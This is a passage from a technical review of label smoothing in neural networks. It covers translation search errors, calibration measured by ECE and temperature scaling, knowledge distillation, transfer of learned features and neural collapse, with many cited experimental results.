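Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, found another reason for the losses. In two standard datasets, between 1.1% and 2.0% of the training pairs had a target sentence that was largely a copy of the source. Their model gave the first word of a copy a low probability but, after about three words, continued copying with near certainty. A narrow beam discards the copy at the first word, but a wide beam can keep it long enough for its later words, each with a probability close to 1, to put it ahead of genuine translations. When Ott and colleagues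 replaced 1% of the translations in a clean dataset with copies, BLEU at a beam size of 20 fell by 3.3 points.

### Probability spread over too many translations

Ott and colleagues also tested whether a model's distribution over whole translations matches that of human translators. For English to French, 10,000 samples per sentence covered only 24.9% of the model's probability on average. Most sentences have many valid translations, so low coverage is not necessarily a fault. They therefore designed tests that compare the model with human translators.

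One of these was set-level calibration. For each source sentence, they collected 200 translations by beam search and added up the model's probabilities for them. If the probabilities are accurate, then for example, among sentences with a total near 0.3, about 30% of the sets should contain the human translation. They sorted the sentences into ten groups by total and found that the totals closely matched how often the sets contained the human translation.

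Another test showed that the model spread its probability too widely. Two human translations of the same English sentence into French had an average BLEU score of 44.5 when compared with each other, while two samples from the model scored 28.6. For German, the figures were 32.1 and 24.2. These results are compatible with the set-level test, which checks only the total probability of the translations that beam search finds, on average 22.4%. It does not check how the model distributes the rest, much of which went to poor translations.

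Ott and colleagues did not investigate why the probability was spread out, but they suspected that neural networks cannot easily concentrate probability on one sentence without giving some to similar ones. In *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020) call the spread "an obvious consequence of label smoothing", but note that Ott and colleagues do not document using it.

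The documents are inconsistent about whether Ott and colleagues' models were trained with label smoothing. Ott and colleagues give plain cross-entropy as their loss and say they used pre-trained models from fairseq. The toolkit's front page, Facebook AI Research's *FAIR Sequence-to-Sequence Toolkit (PyTorch)*, lists such models without naming their loss, and its example training command doesn't use smoothing. But another set of instructions from the same laboratory sets ε to 0.1 for the same kind of model and the same datasets. Edunov and colleagues, a group that includes Ott and all three of Ott's co-authors, also used smoothing for English-to-French translation.

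The published numbers suggest that the English-to-French model was not trained with label smoothing. At the optimum for ε = 0.1, smoothing would reduce the probability of a likely 25-token translation to 0.9²⁵, or 7%, of its true value. The totals in the set-level test would then have been far too low, but they matched. For some very short sentences, the 200 translations held nearly all the probability, whereas a smoothed optimum would allow at most 0.81 for one word followed by EOS. The sample translation on the toolkit's front page has an average log probability of −0.064 per token, or a probability of 0.94, which is above the smoothed limit of 0.9.

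None of this is proof, because trained networks can depart from the optimum. The model's perplexity was almost the same on training data (2.54) and validation data (2.56), so there was little overconfidence from overfitting for smoothing to cancel out.

Models can spread their probability widely even without smoothing. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020), 1,000 samples from unsmoothed translation models covered on average between 16.4% and 57.8% of the probability, depending on the language pair. But smoothing can make the problem worse. Roberts and colleagues trained the type of network that Ott and colleagues had studied, with and without smoothing, and found that smoothing made sampled translations less like human ones. It made little difference to translations from beam search, so developers who used only beam search could easily miss the effect.

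## 2019 to 2022: does smoothing make confidence match accuracy?

Spreading probability over more tokens does harm if a model's probabilities were already right, but it can help if they were too extreme. To find out which, researchers compare a model's confidence, meaning the probability of its top choice, with how often that choice is correct. A model is perfectly calibrated if its predictions with confidence 0.8 are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other value.

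### Measuring calibration

A test set rarely contains many predictions with exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The expected calibration error, ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. With nₘ of the n predictions in bin m, it is

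ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, which fall into three bins:

| Confidence range | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 200 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.09. Overall confidence averages 0.81 and overall accuracy is 0.74, a gap of only 0.07, because the underconfident bin partly offsets the two overconfident ones.

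Horowitz and Gal (2026) point out in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* that errors inside a single bin can cancel in the same way. The result also depends on how the bins are drawn. Even a low ECE doesn't mean that the confidences are informative. If the classifier above gave every answer a confidence of 0.74, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help find the wrong answers. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for that purpose. ECE also ignores how a model divides the remaining probability among the other classes.

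### Overconfidence in the networks of 2017

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the image and text classifiers of the time were mostly overconfident, typically with an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10. On CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, a five-layer network of a 1998 design had an ECE of 0.049, while a much more accurate 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 0.165.

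Guo and colleagues found that calibration worsened as they made networks deeper or wider, and improved with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The training curves suggest that calibration worsens because a large network can keep lowering the loss by widening its logit gaps after it classifies nearly all its training images correctly. In one run on CIFAR-100, the test loss got worse late in training while the test error fell from 29% to 27%, so the network was overfitting its probabilities but not its choice of class. Guo and colleagues don't claim to have proved that size or weak regularization causes poor calibration.

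Their remedy was temperature scaling. After training, they chose the temperature T that gave the lowest cross-entropy on held-out data and applied it to every prediction. This lowered the 110-layer network's ECE from 0.165 to 0.013 without changing its accuracy.

### Smoothing as an alternative to temperature scaling

Müller and colleagues tested whether label smoothing could calibrate a network during training, with no adjustment afterwards. The table gives their ECE values:

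| Task | Network | Hard targets | Hard targets, temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | 0.150 | 0.021 (T = 1.9) | 0.024 (ε = 0.05) |
| ImageNet | Inception-v4 | 0.071 | 0.022 (T = 1.4) | 0.035 (ε = 0.1) |
| English to German | Transformer | 0.056 | 0.018 (T = 1.13) | 0.019 (ε = 0.1) |

Label smoothing removed between half and five sixths of the calibration error. Temperature scaling removed slightly more on two tasks and clearly more on ImageNet, where Müller and colleagues had not extensively tuned the smoothing strength ε.

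For translation, temperature scaling matched smoothing on ECE but not on BLEU. Moving the smoothed Transformer's temperature T away from 1 worsened both its calibration and its BLEU score.

The smoothed Transformer can have lower ECE despite its worse likelihood because ECE depends only on the top token. Take the earlier example in which A, B and C follow a context with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose a smoothed model gives A exactly 0.7 but spreads 0.1 over tokens that never occur in this context, leaving B and C with 0.133 and 0.067. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but its perplexity is 2.52 instead of the best possible 2.23, and a tenth of its samples are tokens that never occur in this context.

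### Why a biased target can improve calibration

In theory, smoothing should make a well-fitted model underconfident. If the top class has true probability q, its probability at the smoothed optimum is (1 − ε)q + ε/K. With ε = 0.1, many classes and q = 0.95, the confidence is about 0.855, while the prediction is right 95% of the time. The shortfall is ε(q − 1/K), and averaging it over all inputs gives

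ECE = ε(a − 1/K)

where a is the model's accuracy. A model that fits the smoothed targets perfectly therefore has an ECE of nearly ε times its accuracy.

Calibration improves only if this underconfidence offsets overconfidence from another source, such as overfitting. If smoothing multiplied every confidence in the three-bin example by 0.9 and left the accuracies and bins unchanged, the average confidences would become 0.495, 0.675 and 0.855, and the ECE would fall from 0.09 to 0.031. Most of the remaining error would come from the lowest bin, which was already underconfident. If the confidences had matched the accuracies from the start, the same change would have raised the ECE from zero to 0.074.

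In a real network, a small ε can lower confidence much more than this. Müller and colleagues' ResNet-56 was about 72% accurate on CIFAR-100. With hard targets it was overconfident throughout, so its average confidence must have been about 0.87. Multiplying that by 0.95 gives 0.83. But after smoothing the ECE was 0.024, so the average confidence was within 0.024 of the accuracy and probably no higher than 0.75.

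A likely reason is that smoothing limits the logit gaps on training images, and gaps shrink further on unfamiliar ones. With 100 classes and ε = 0.05, the smoothed loss is lowest at a logit gap of 7.5. Suppose a network trained on hard targets has reached a gap of 15, and both networks' gaps shrink to 60% of their training values on a harder test image. If all the wrong classes have equal logits, confidence falls from nearly 1 to 0.99 in the network trained on hard targets, and from 0.95 to 0.48 in the smoothed one.

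Too much smoothing should then produce underconfidence. In *The Devil is in the Margin*, Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 with five values of ε on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Accuracy stayed between 65.0% and 65.8%. The last column below shows the ECE that the formula above gives for each accuracy.

| ε | Measured ECE | ε(a − 1/K) |
|---|---|---|
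| 0 | 0.037 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| 0.1 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| 0.2 | 0.121 | 0.130 |
| 0.3 | 0.180 | 0.195 |

At ε = 0.1 and above, the network was about as badly calibrated as a perfect fit to the smoothed targets would be. ECE ignores the direction of the error, so the match at 0.05 could be a coincidence, with some bins overconfident and others underconfident. On this dataset, the 0.1 that Szegedy and colleagues chose for ImageNet made calibration clearly worse than no smoothing.

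The best ε also varies between datasets. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, tried five values from 0.01 to 0.09 on four datasets. ECE was lowest at 0.01 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers on which the network was 95% accurate, and at 0.05 for CIFAR-10. It was lowest at 0.09, the largest value they tried, for CIFAR-100 and for 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online messages sorted by topic. Accuracy was lower and overconfidence much greater on these two datasets. For CIFAR-10, the best ε fell as the amount of training data grew. This fits the offsetting explanation, since a network with more data overfits less and has less overconfidence to offset.

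### Temperature scaling after smoothing

If smoothing only lowered every confidence by the right amount, temperature scaling should work equally well with or without it. Wang, Feng and Zhang tested this on the same four datasets, averaging the ECE over five runs:

| Dataset | Hard targets | Smoothing | Hard targets, then scaling | Smoothing, then scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
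| CIFAR-10 | 0.064 | 0.027 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.195 | 0.023 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.208 | 0.059 | 0.031 | 0.052 |

Before scaling, the smoothed networks were better calibrated on all four datasets. After scaling, they were worse on three and equal on the fourth, even though Wang, Feng and Zhang had chosen each ε by its ECE on the test data, which favours smoothing.

Temperature scaling helped the smoothed networks little because their best temperatures were already close to 1, between 0.96 and 1.11, compared with 1.82 to 4.18 for networks trained on hard targets. The remaining error included both overconfidence and underconfidence. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed network was still overconfident in its least certain predictions after scaling, and raising the single temperature to correct them would also lower confidence in all the others.

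Wang, Feng and Zhang conclude that smoothing matches average confidence to average accuracy without calibrating individual predictions. They say this is because smoothing gives easy and hard images very similar logits. A more flexible correction, which replaces each confidence with the measured accuracy of similar predictions on held-out data, removed most of the difference on SVHN and 20 Newsgroups. The networks trained on hard targets still did slightly better on all four datasets.

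Horowitz and Gal found largely the same thing in their 2026 experiments. They trained networks with eight methods, including label smoothing and plain cross-entropy, then applied temperature scaling to each network. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the methods' ECEs ranged from 0.022 to 0.063 before scaling and from 0.005 to 0.011 after it. So fitting a single temperature after training can provide much of the ECE improvement gained by lowering confidence during training.

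After scaling, the smoothed networks had worse test cross-entropy than those trained on hard targets in all five image comparisons, for example 0.895 against 0.849 for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Horowitz and Gal note that the smoothed loss is not a proper scoring rule, so the true distribution does not minimize it. But on 20 Newsgroups, smoothing gave the lower cross-entropy, 0.636 against 0.731. With little training data, less overfitting can apparently outweigh the bias in the target.

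### Penalizing only large gaps

Liu and colleagues tried to keep the benefit of smoothing without its built-in underconfidence. They showed that the uniform part of the smoothed loss is approximately a penalty proportional to the gaps between the top logit and the others, which pulls the logits together even when the gaps are already small. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) applies the same argument to large language models.

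Margin-based label smoothing penalizes only gaps larger than a margin m:

loss = H(t, p) + λ Σₖ max(0, maxⱼ zⱼ − zₖ − m)

Here H(t, p) is ordinary cross-entropy with the hard target, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Liu and colleagues used λ = 0.1, with m = 6 for CIFAR-10 and m = 10 for Tiny-ImageNet. If no gap in an input's true distribution exceeds m, the penalty is zero at that distribution, so the average loss is lowest there. If only one class is possible, the loss with these settings is lowest when the gap is exactly m, which gives a confidence of 0.978 with ten classes and m = 6, or 0.991 with 200 classes and m = 10. Under ordinary smoothing with ε = 0.05, the corresponding confidences are 0.955 and 0.950.

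Liu and colleagues report these ECE values:

| Dataset | Network | Hard targets | Smoothing, ε = 0.05 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 0.059 | 0.028 | 0.012 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| Bird species | ResNet-101 | 0.068 | 0.052 | 0.028 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Text classifier | 0.228 | 0.081 | 0.054 |
| Labelling every pixel | ResNet-50 | 0.083 | 0.094 | 0.079 |

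The margin version had the lowest calibration error on every task, with accuracy similar to ordinary smoothing. When labelling pixels, ordinary smoothing was worse than hard targets. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because Liu and colleagues tuned m on validation data but took ε = 0.05 from earlier work. The margin version's lead on CIFAR-10 also shrank by more than half when each bin held the same number of predictions, with errors of 0.032 for the margin version and 0.039 for ordinary smoothing.

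Later results confirm only part of this. In *FedLAS*, Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026) also found a clear advantage for the margin version on CIFAR-10 and a smaller one on Tiny-ImageNet, but almost none on CIFAR-100. On the bird images, ordinary smoothing did better, with an ECE of 0.035 on a ResNet-101 compared with 0.056 for the margin version. They ran each bird experiment only once, and their ECE with hard targets was 0.121, far above Liu and colleagues' 0.068 for the same type of network, so the training set-ups evidently differed.

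Bahavan and colleagues also measured overconfidence and underconfidence separately. With hard targets, almost all of the calibration error came from overconfidence. Both kinds of smoothing reduced overconfidence but increased underconfidence. On CIFAR-100, the margin version's ECE of 0.050 consisted of 0.026 from overconfident bins and 0.024 from underconfident ones. This is direct evidence for the offsetting explanation and shows that the margin does not fully prevent underconfidence.

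Their own method therefore adjusts the strength of smoothing for each example according to how confident the network appears to be. Adding it to ordinary smoothing lowered the ECE in four of six comparisons on the standard image datasets and raised it in the other two.

### Translation models that read their own output

Müller and colleagues measured the Transformer's calibration while giving it the correct earlier words at each step. In use, a translation model continues from its own words, including its mistakes. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation*, measured both conditions for an English-to-German Transformer trained with label smoothing. Its ECE was 0.014 when it was given the correct earlier words and 0.158 when it continued from its own.

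Some of this difference may come from how correctness was measured rather than from real miscalibration. Wang, Tu and colleagues decided which generated words were correct by aligning each output with one human translation and counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. A good translation that uses different words is therefore counted as partly wrong, which makes the model look more overconfident than it is.

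Comparing training methods is more informative, because the same scoring applies to all. The models below all used dropout, a regularization method that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Shares are of generated tokens, and the beam size is 10 except in the last column.

| Training targets | ECE | Overconfident | Underconfident | BLEU | BLEU, beam size 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
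| Hard | 0.208 | 52.3% | 10.1% | 27.52 | 26.93 |
| Smoothed | 0.143 | 39.7% | 14.1% | 27.65 | 27.68 |
| Graduated smoothing | 0.051 | 29.1% | 31.6% | 27.76 | 28.07 |

Ordinary smoothing lowered the ECE by about a third, again by replacing some overconfidence with underconfidence. It made little difference to BLEU with the narrow beam but prevented the loss of quality with the wide one.

Wang, Tu and colleagues proposed a variant called graduated smoothing. They first trained a model with ordinary smoothing and used it to estimate the confidence of every token in the training data. Then they trained a new model with ε = 0.3 where that confidence was above 0.7, no smoothing where it was below 0.3, and ε = 0.1 in between. The ECE fell by almost two thirds compared with ordinary smoothing, but the model was now underconfident on nearly a third of the tokens. BLEU improved by only 0.1 to 0.4 points.

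These figures are for single tokens. Huang, Luo and colleagues (2021) note in *Context-Aware Selective Label Smoothing for Calibrating Sequence Recognition Model* that underconfidence compounds over whole outputs, so a sequence of L tokens has a confidence of only about (1 − ε)ᴸ even if every token is right.

### Image models that are already underconfident

The case for smoothing as a calibration method rests on the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues found in 2017, but some newer image models are underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT were all underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer had 81.8% and 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016.

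Hekler and colleagues compared finished models, so they could not tell which part of the training lowered the confidence. Label smoothing is one possible cause, since a perfect fit to smoothed targets with ε = 0.1 would by itself give an ECE of 0.086 at ConvNeXt's accuracy. Other regularization methods can also lower confidence. Further smoothing would probably make an underconfident model's calibration worse.

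Underconfidence on clean images can be useful when images are blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted, because corruption lowers accuracy faster than confidence. As corruption got worse, the older models became even more overconfident, whereas the ECE of the newer ones fell. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images can undo this benefit. At the two most severe levels of corruption, it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034.

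## 2019 to 2024: tighter clusters and lost information about similar classes

Label smoothing lowers a network's confidence in its top choice and also changes the scores of the wrong classes. In a network trained on hard targets, these scores can reflect how much a particular poodle looks like another breed of dog or like a fish. The smoothed target is the same for every wrong class, so training on it should remove such differences. Müller and colleagues looked for this effect inside the network, then tested whether it matters for a second network trained on the first one's outputs.

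### Distances in the last layer

The last layer of a classifier receives a vector of features x and computes each logit zₖ as the dot product of x with a weight vector wₖ, which Müller and colleagues call the template of class k. The squared distance between the features and a template is

‖x − wₖ‖² = ‖x‖² − 2zₖ + ‖wₖ‖²

The first term is the same for every class, and the last usually varies little between classes. So a higher logit means a closer template, and equal logits mean equal distances. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the optimal logit gap of 9.1 makes the squared distance to each wrong template about 18.2 larger than to the correct one.

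Müller and colleagues showed this in two dimensions by picking three classes, finding the plane through their templates and projecting the features of images from those classes onto it. For airplanes, automobiles and birds from CIFAR-10, training with hard targets produced broad clusters, while smoothing with ε = 0.1 produced tight ones at the corners of a regular triangle. The two networks were almost equally accurate, at 86.8% and 86.7%, so the geometry can change a lot without any gain in accuracy.

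Müller and colleagues found a different pattern when they projected ImageNet photographs of two similar classes, toy poodles and miniature poodles, and a dissimilar one, tench (a kind of fish). With hard targets, the two poodle clusters lay close together, and there was a continuous range of positions between the poodles and the fish, so a photograph's position partly indicated how much that poodle resembled a tench. With smoothing, the poodles lay along an arc at about the same distance from the tench template, and this information almost disappeared. Neither network separated the two breeds cleanly, even on training images.

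The clusters were tightest on the training images. On CIFAR-100 validation images they spread towards the centre, so a smoothed network can still give a range of confidences on new images.

### Teaching one network with another

In knowledge distillation, a student network learns from the output probabilities of a trained teacher network, which is usually larger. These probabilities replace or supplement the labels. Developers often raise the temperature T of both networks during this training because the teacher's probabilities for wrong classes can otherwise be too small to affect the loss.

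*Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues, 2022) repeats an example from the 2015 paper by Hinton and colleagues that introduced this form of distillation. A teacher might give an image of a handwritten 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7. At a temperature of 3, these become about 0.01 and 0.001 times the top class's probability, large enough for the student to learn that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7.

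Smoothing almost removes such small differences. If those were the true probabilities, the smoothed optimum with ten classes and ε = 0.1 would give 0.0100009 to 3 and 0.0100000009 to 7, and no practical temperature could recover the difference. Smoothing preserves real ambiguity much better, because it barely changes the ratios between likely classes.

The probabilities a teacher model assigns to wrong classes help student models. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), replacing the teacher's soft outputs with hard labels removed the advantage of distillation when training data were scarce.

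Müller and colleagues first noticed a problem on MNIST. They trained a teacher on randomly shifted digits with hard targets and dropout, then distilled it into a narrower student that saw only unshifted digits. They repeated this with label smoothing in place of dropout:

| Teacher's training | Teacher's test error | Student's test error |
|---|---|---|
| Hard targets and dropout | 0.67% | 0.74% |
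| Label smoothing | 0.59% | 0.91% |

The second student, trained by the better teacher, made 17 more errors than the first on the 10,000 test digits. But only one of the teachers used dropout, so this result alone cannot show that smoothing caused the extra errors.

A larger experiment on CIFAR-10 used ResNet-56 as the teacher and the older AlexNet as the student. Müller and colleagues varied the softness of the teacher's outputs either by raising the temperature of a teacher trained on hard targets or by training teachers with larger values of ε and distilling at T = 1. To compare the two methods, they measured the average probability each teacher assigned to wrong classes. They also trained students on smoothed labels without a teacher.

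Every student of the hard-target teacher beat the students trained directly on smoothed labels. The students of smoothed teachers did no better than students trained without a teacher, and sometimes did worse, even though smoothing had improved the teachers' accuracy. This result would be expected if the teachers had fitted their targets closely, because a teacher that fits smoothed targets perfectly outputs those targets, and distilling it at T = 1 is then the same as label smoothing.

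Müller and colleagues also estimated how much the difference between two logits reveals about which training image the network has received, using 600 randomly shifted images from two classes. This measure, called mutual information, can in theory range from 0 to ln 600 (about 6.4), and it equals ln 2 (about 0.7) if the logits reveal only the class. The estimate rose early in training and then fell slowly, both with smoothing and with hard targets. It fell further with smoothing, to slightly above ln 2, which means that the network lost more information about individual images.

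### Does the answer depend on temperature?

In *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) agreed that smoothing erases information but disputed that this harms student models. They argued that a student seldom needs information about how much a poodle resembles a tench, because the two are easy to tell apart. It does need to separate toy poodles from miniature poodles, and in their projections smoothing moved the centres of those two clusters further apart.

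They distilled a ResNet-50 at T = 1, using the teacher's outputs instead of labels. The table shows average accuracy over three runs on ImageNet and on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species.

| Dataset | Network | Hard-target teacher | Smoothed teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Teacher | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 student | 71.4% | 71.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 student | 76.3% | 77.1% |
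| CUB | Teacher | 79.9% | 81.5% |
| CUB | ResNet-18 student | 77.1% | 78.4% |
| CUB | ResNet-50 student | 80.9% | 82.4% |

All four students did better with a smoothed teacher. On CUB, the smoothed teacher was 1.6 points more accurate than the unsmoothed one, a slightly larger gain than either student's, so the students may have benefited from the teacher's higher accuracy. The ImageNet results are better evidence for Shen and colleagues' view, because the smoothed and unsmoothed teachers were almost equally accurate.

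Shen and colleagues also proposed a measure of erased information, based on how much a teacher's output probabilities vary within a class. In a ResNet-50, smoothing lowered this variance only from 0.322 to 0.311. But the measure sums squared differences over all classes, so the largest probabilities dominate it, and it could miss a large loss of information in the small ones.

When the teacher was trained with label smoothing, its average output over all images of a class still reflected the relations between classes. This is compatible with what Müller and colleagues found, because the average can still show that poodles resemble other dogs more than fish, even if the individual outputs no longer show which poodles most resemble other dogs.

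Chandrasegaran and colleagues tried to reconcile the two sides by varying the temperature. The table gives percentage accuracy for image classification and BLEU for English-to-German translation, again averaged over three runs. MobileNet-V2 has about a seventh of the teacher's parameters.

| Task and student | Teacher's targets | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Hard | 71.5 | 71.3 | 69.6 |
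| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Smoothed | 71.6 | 68.4 | 66.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Hard | 76.5 | 76.2 | 75.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Smoothed | 77.0 | 76.1 | 75.8 |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | Hard | 80.2 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | Smoothed | 80.9 | 80.4 | 78.2 |
| CUB, MobileNet-V2 | Hard | 81.1 | 81.9 | 81.3 |
| CUB, MobileNet-V2 | Smoothed | 81.7 | 80.6 | 79.0 |
| Translation, Transformer | Hard | 24.9 | 23.1 | 22.0 |
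| Translation, Transformer | Smoothed | 25.1 | 23.4 | 22.1 |

At temperature T = 1, the smoothed teacher always produced the better student. Raising the temperature made all of its students worse but improved both CUB students of the hard-target teacher. Chandrasegaran and colleagues therefore recommend distilling from smoothed teachers at T = 1.

They attribute the losses to what they call systematic diffusion. A teacher trained with label smoothing still gives a standard poodle a higher probability of being a miniature or toy poodle than of being something unrelated. A higher temperature brings those probabilities closer to that of the correct class, which pulls the student's clusters for similar classes back together and undoes the benefit that Shen and colleagues described. For ten ImageNet classes, they measured how the distances between cluster centres changed when the temperature rose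 from T = 1 to T = 3. On training images, all ten moved closer to similar classes, relative to their distances from the others, but only by about 0.4% to 4%. It is unclear whether such small shifts can account for a five-point loss of accuracy.

The number of classes may matter too. Chandrasegaran and colleagues treat the unrelated classes as negligible even at higher temperatures, but although each one has little probability, their combined probability can be large. At the smoothed optimum with 1,000 classes and ε = 0.1, the correct class has a probability of 0.90 at T = 1, but 0.09 at T = 2 and 0.02 at T = 3. The student is then trained mostly to match a nearly uniform distribution over 999 wrong classes. With 200 classes, the correct class still has a probability of 0.18 at T = 2, which may be why the ResNet-18 student lost much less on CUB than on ImageNet.

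According to Chandrasegaran and colleagues, Müller and colleagues found worse students because they distilled at higher temperatures. But the smoothed teachers in the CIFAR-10 experiment used T = 1, so temperature does not fully resolve the dispute. The choice of comparison probably explains part of the disagreement. Müller and colleagues let the hard-target teacher use a range of temperatures, while Shen and colleagues fixed it at 1. If each teacher uses its best temperature from the table, the CUB results are nearly tied. The students of the hard-target and smoothed teachers score 80.8 and 80.9, respectively, with ResNet-18, and 81.9 and 81.7 with MobileNet. The translation results offer little support for the idea that systematic diffusion is specific to smoothing, because higher temperatures hurt the students of both teachers about equally.

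The safest reading is that a smoothed teacher can produce a good student at T = 1, but raising the temperature helps less. Later work on distillation has sought more selective ways to soften a teacher's outputs. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) reports that adapting the outputs to each example preserves more useful information than applying a fixed amount of smoothing.

### Features that fit the training classes too closely

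The same loss of detail can matter when a developer reuses a network for a new task. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for each of nine losses. Label smoothing raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.6%. The researchers then froze the networks and trained a linear classifier on their last-layer features for each of eight other image datasets.

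The smoothed features did worse on seven of the eight datasets. Accuracy fell from 60.3% to 54.8% for identifying car models and from 74.6% to 72.7% for identifying dishes. The exception was a set of cat and dog breeds, where accuracy rose from 92.0% to 92.9%. Of the 37 breeds in that set, 25 are also ImageNet classes, so the new task largely overlapped with the original ImageNet task.

Kornblith and colleagues measured how tightly the features clustered by dividing the average distance between images of the same class by the average distance between all images, then subtracting the result from one. This measure of class separation rose from 0.349 with hard targets to 0.420 with smoothing. *MaxSup* (2025), which proposes an alternative to smoothing, also reports that smoothing compresses the features within each class.

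All eight alternatives to plain cross-entropy, including label smoothing, increased class separation, and losses that separated the classes more tended to produce less transferable features. Squared error had a separation of 0.845 and reached only 15.3% on cars. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that such features overfit to the training classes rather than to the training images. When they retrained only the last layer to recognize the original ImageNet classes from 40,000 images, features with greater separation did better.

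Fine-tuning the whole network on each new task removed the harm. Average accuracy was then 86.2% after training on hard targets and 86.3% after training with smoothing. The different loss functions had mainly changed the last third of the network, and fine-tuning changes much of that part anyway. Smoothing therefore does harm when developers reuse the features without fine-tuning them.

### Neural collapse

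If training continues long after a classifier has fitted its labels, it can lead to neural collapse. The features of all images in a class shrink almost to a single point, their average, and the class averages move as far apart as possible, with equal distances and angles between them. Three class averages form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. The templates take on the same shape.

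In *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024) trained networks on three image datasets for 800 epochs (passes through the data), with hard targets and with ε = 0.05. The smoothed networks collapsed faster and further. At the same tightness within classes, their class averages were also closer to the regular shape. The paper attributes this to the smoothed loss, which, unlike plain cross-entropy, favours equal probabilities for the wrong classes.

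They also solved a simplified model exactly. In this model, the features of each training image can take any values, subject to a penalty on large features and weights. All classes have the same number of images, and there are at least as many features as classes.

The best solution has the same shape for hard and smoothed targets and differs only in size. In both cases, all images of a class have identical features, and all the wrong classes have equal logits. The formula adds a number representing the strength of the penalties to the smoothing strength ε, so the penalties act like additional smoothing. The gap between the correct logit and the wrong ones is the same as if there were no penalties and the smoothing strength were this sum. With ten classes and penalties that contribute 0.01, the gap is 6.9 for hard targets and 5.1 for ε = 0.05. If the sum reaches 1, the features and weights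 shrink to zero and the network predicts a uniform distribution.

A teacher trained on hard targets would therefore lose the same information about individual images if it reached this optimum. It is useful for distillation because training stops before that point in practice, and smoothing removes the information sooner. This fits Müller and colleagues' finding that mutual information declined with both kinds of target.

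Guo, Ross and colleagues also offer a partial explanation of the faster collapse. Near the optimum, the loss curves more steeply in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent. Smoothing makes the curvature more even. In their formula, the ratio of the steepest to the shallowest curvature is the number of classes times the probability of the correct class. In the ten-class example, smoothing lowers this ratio only from 9.9 to 9.5, so the effect is probably too small to explain much of the difference in speed.

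Language models do not meet the conditions for full collapse. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) trained small models on simple children's stories, with a vocabulary of 29,233 tokens and at most 1,024 features. With so few features, a model cannot give exactly equal logits to all the wrong tokens for every possible correct token. Some tokens are also far more common than others, and the same context can have several continuations. For example, more than half of the training sequences began with "Once upon a time", but a comma followed only three quarters of the time. They still found that larger models and longer training brought partial collapse, with tighter clusters and more evenly spread cluster averages.

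They used ordinary cross-entropy, so their results do not show how much smoothing would add.

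## 2019 to 2021: empty translations and the end-of-sentence token

Wider beams make translations shorter, but even a wide beam examines only a tiny fraction of the possible outputs. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built a search that always finds a model's most probable output. For more than half of their test sentences, that output was the empty translation, which contains only the end-of-sentence token.

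### Searching for the most probable translation

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe, so no program can score them all. Stahlberg and Byrne avoided having to do so by using the fact that each additional token lowers an output's log probability. Their program first runs beam search and records the score of the result. It then explores possible outputs depth-first, following one continuation as far as it can before trying the next. When a partial output scores below the best complete output so far, the program discards it and all its continuations.

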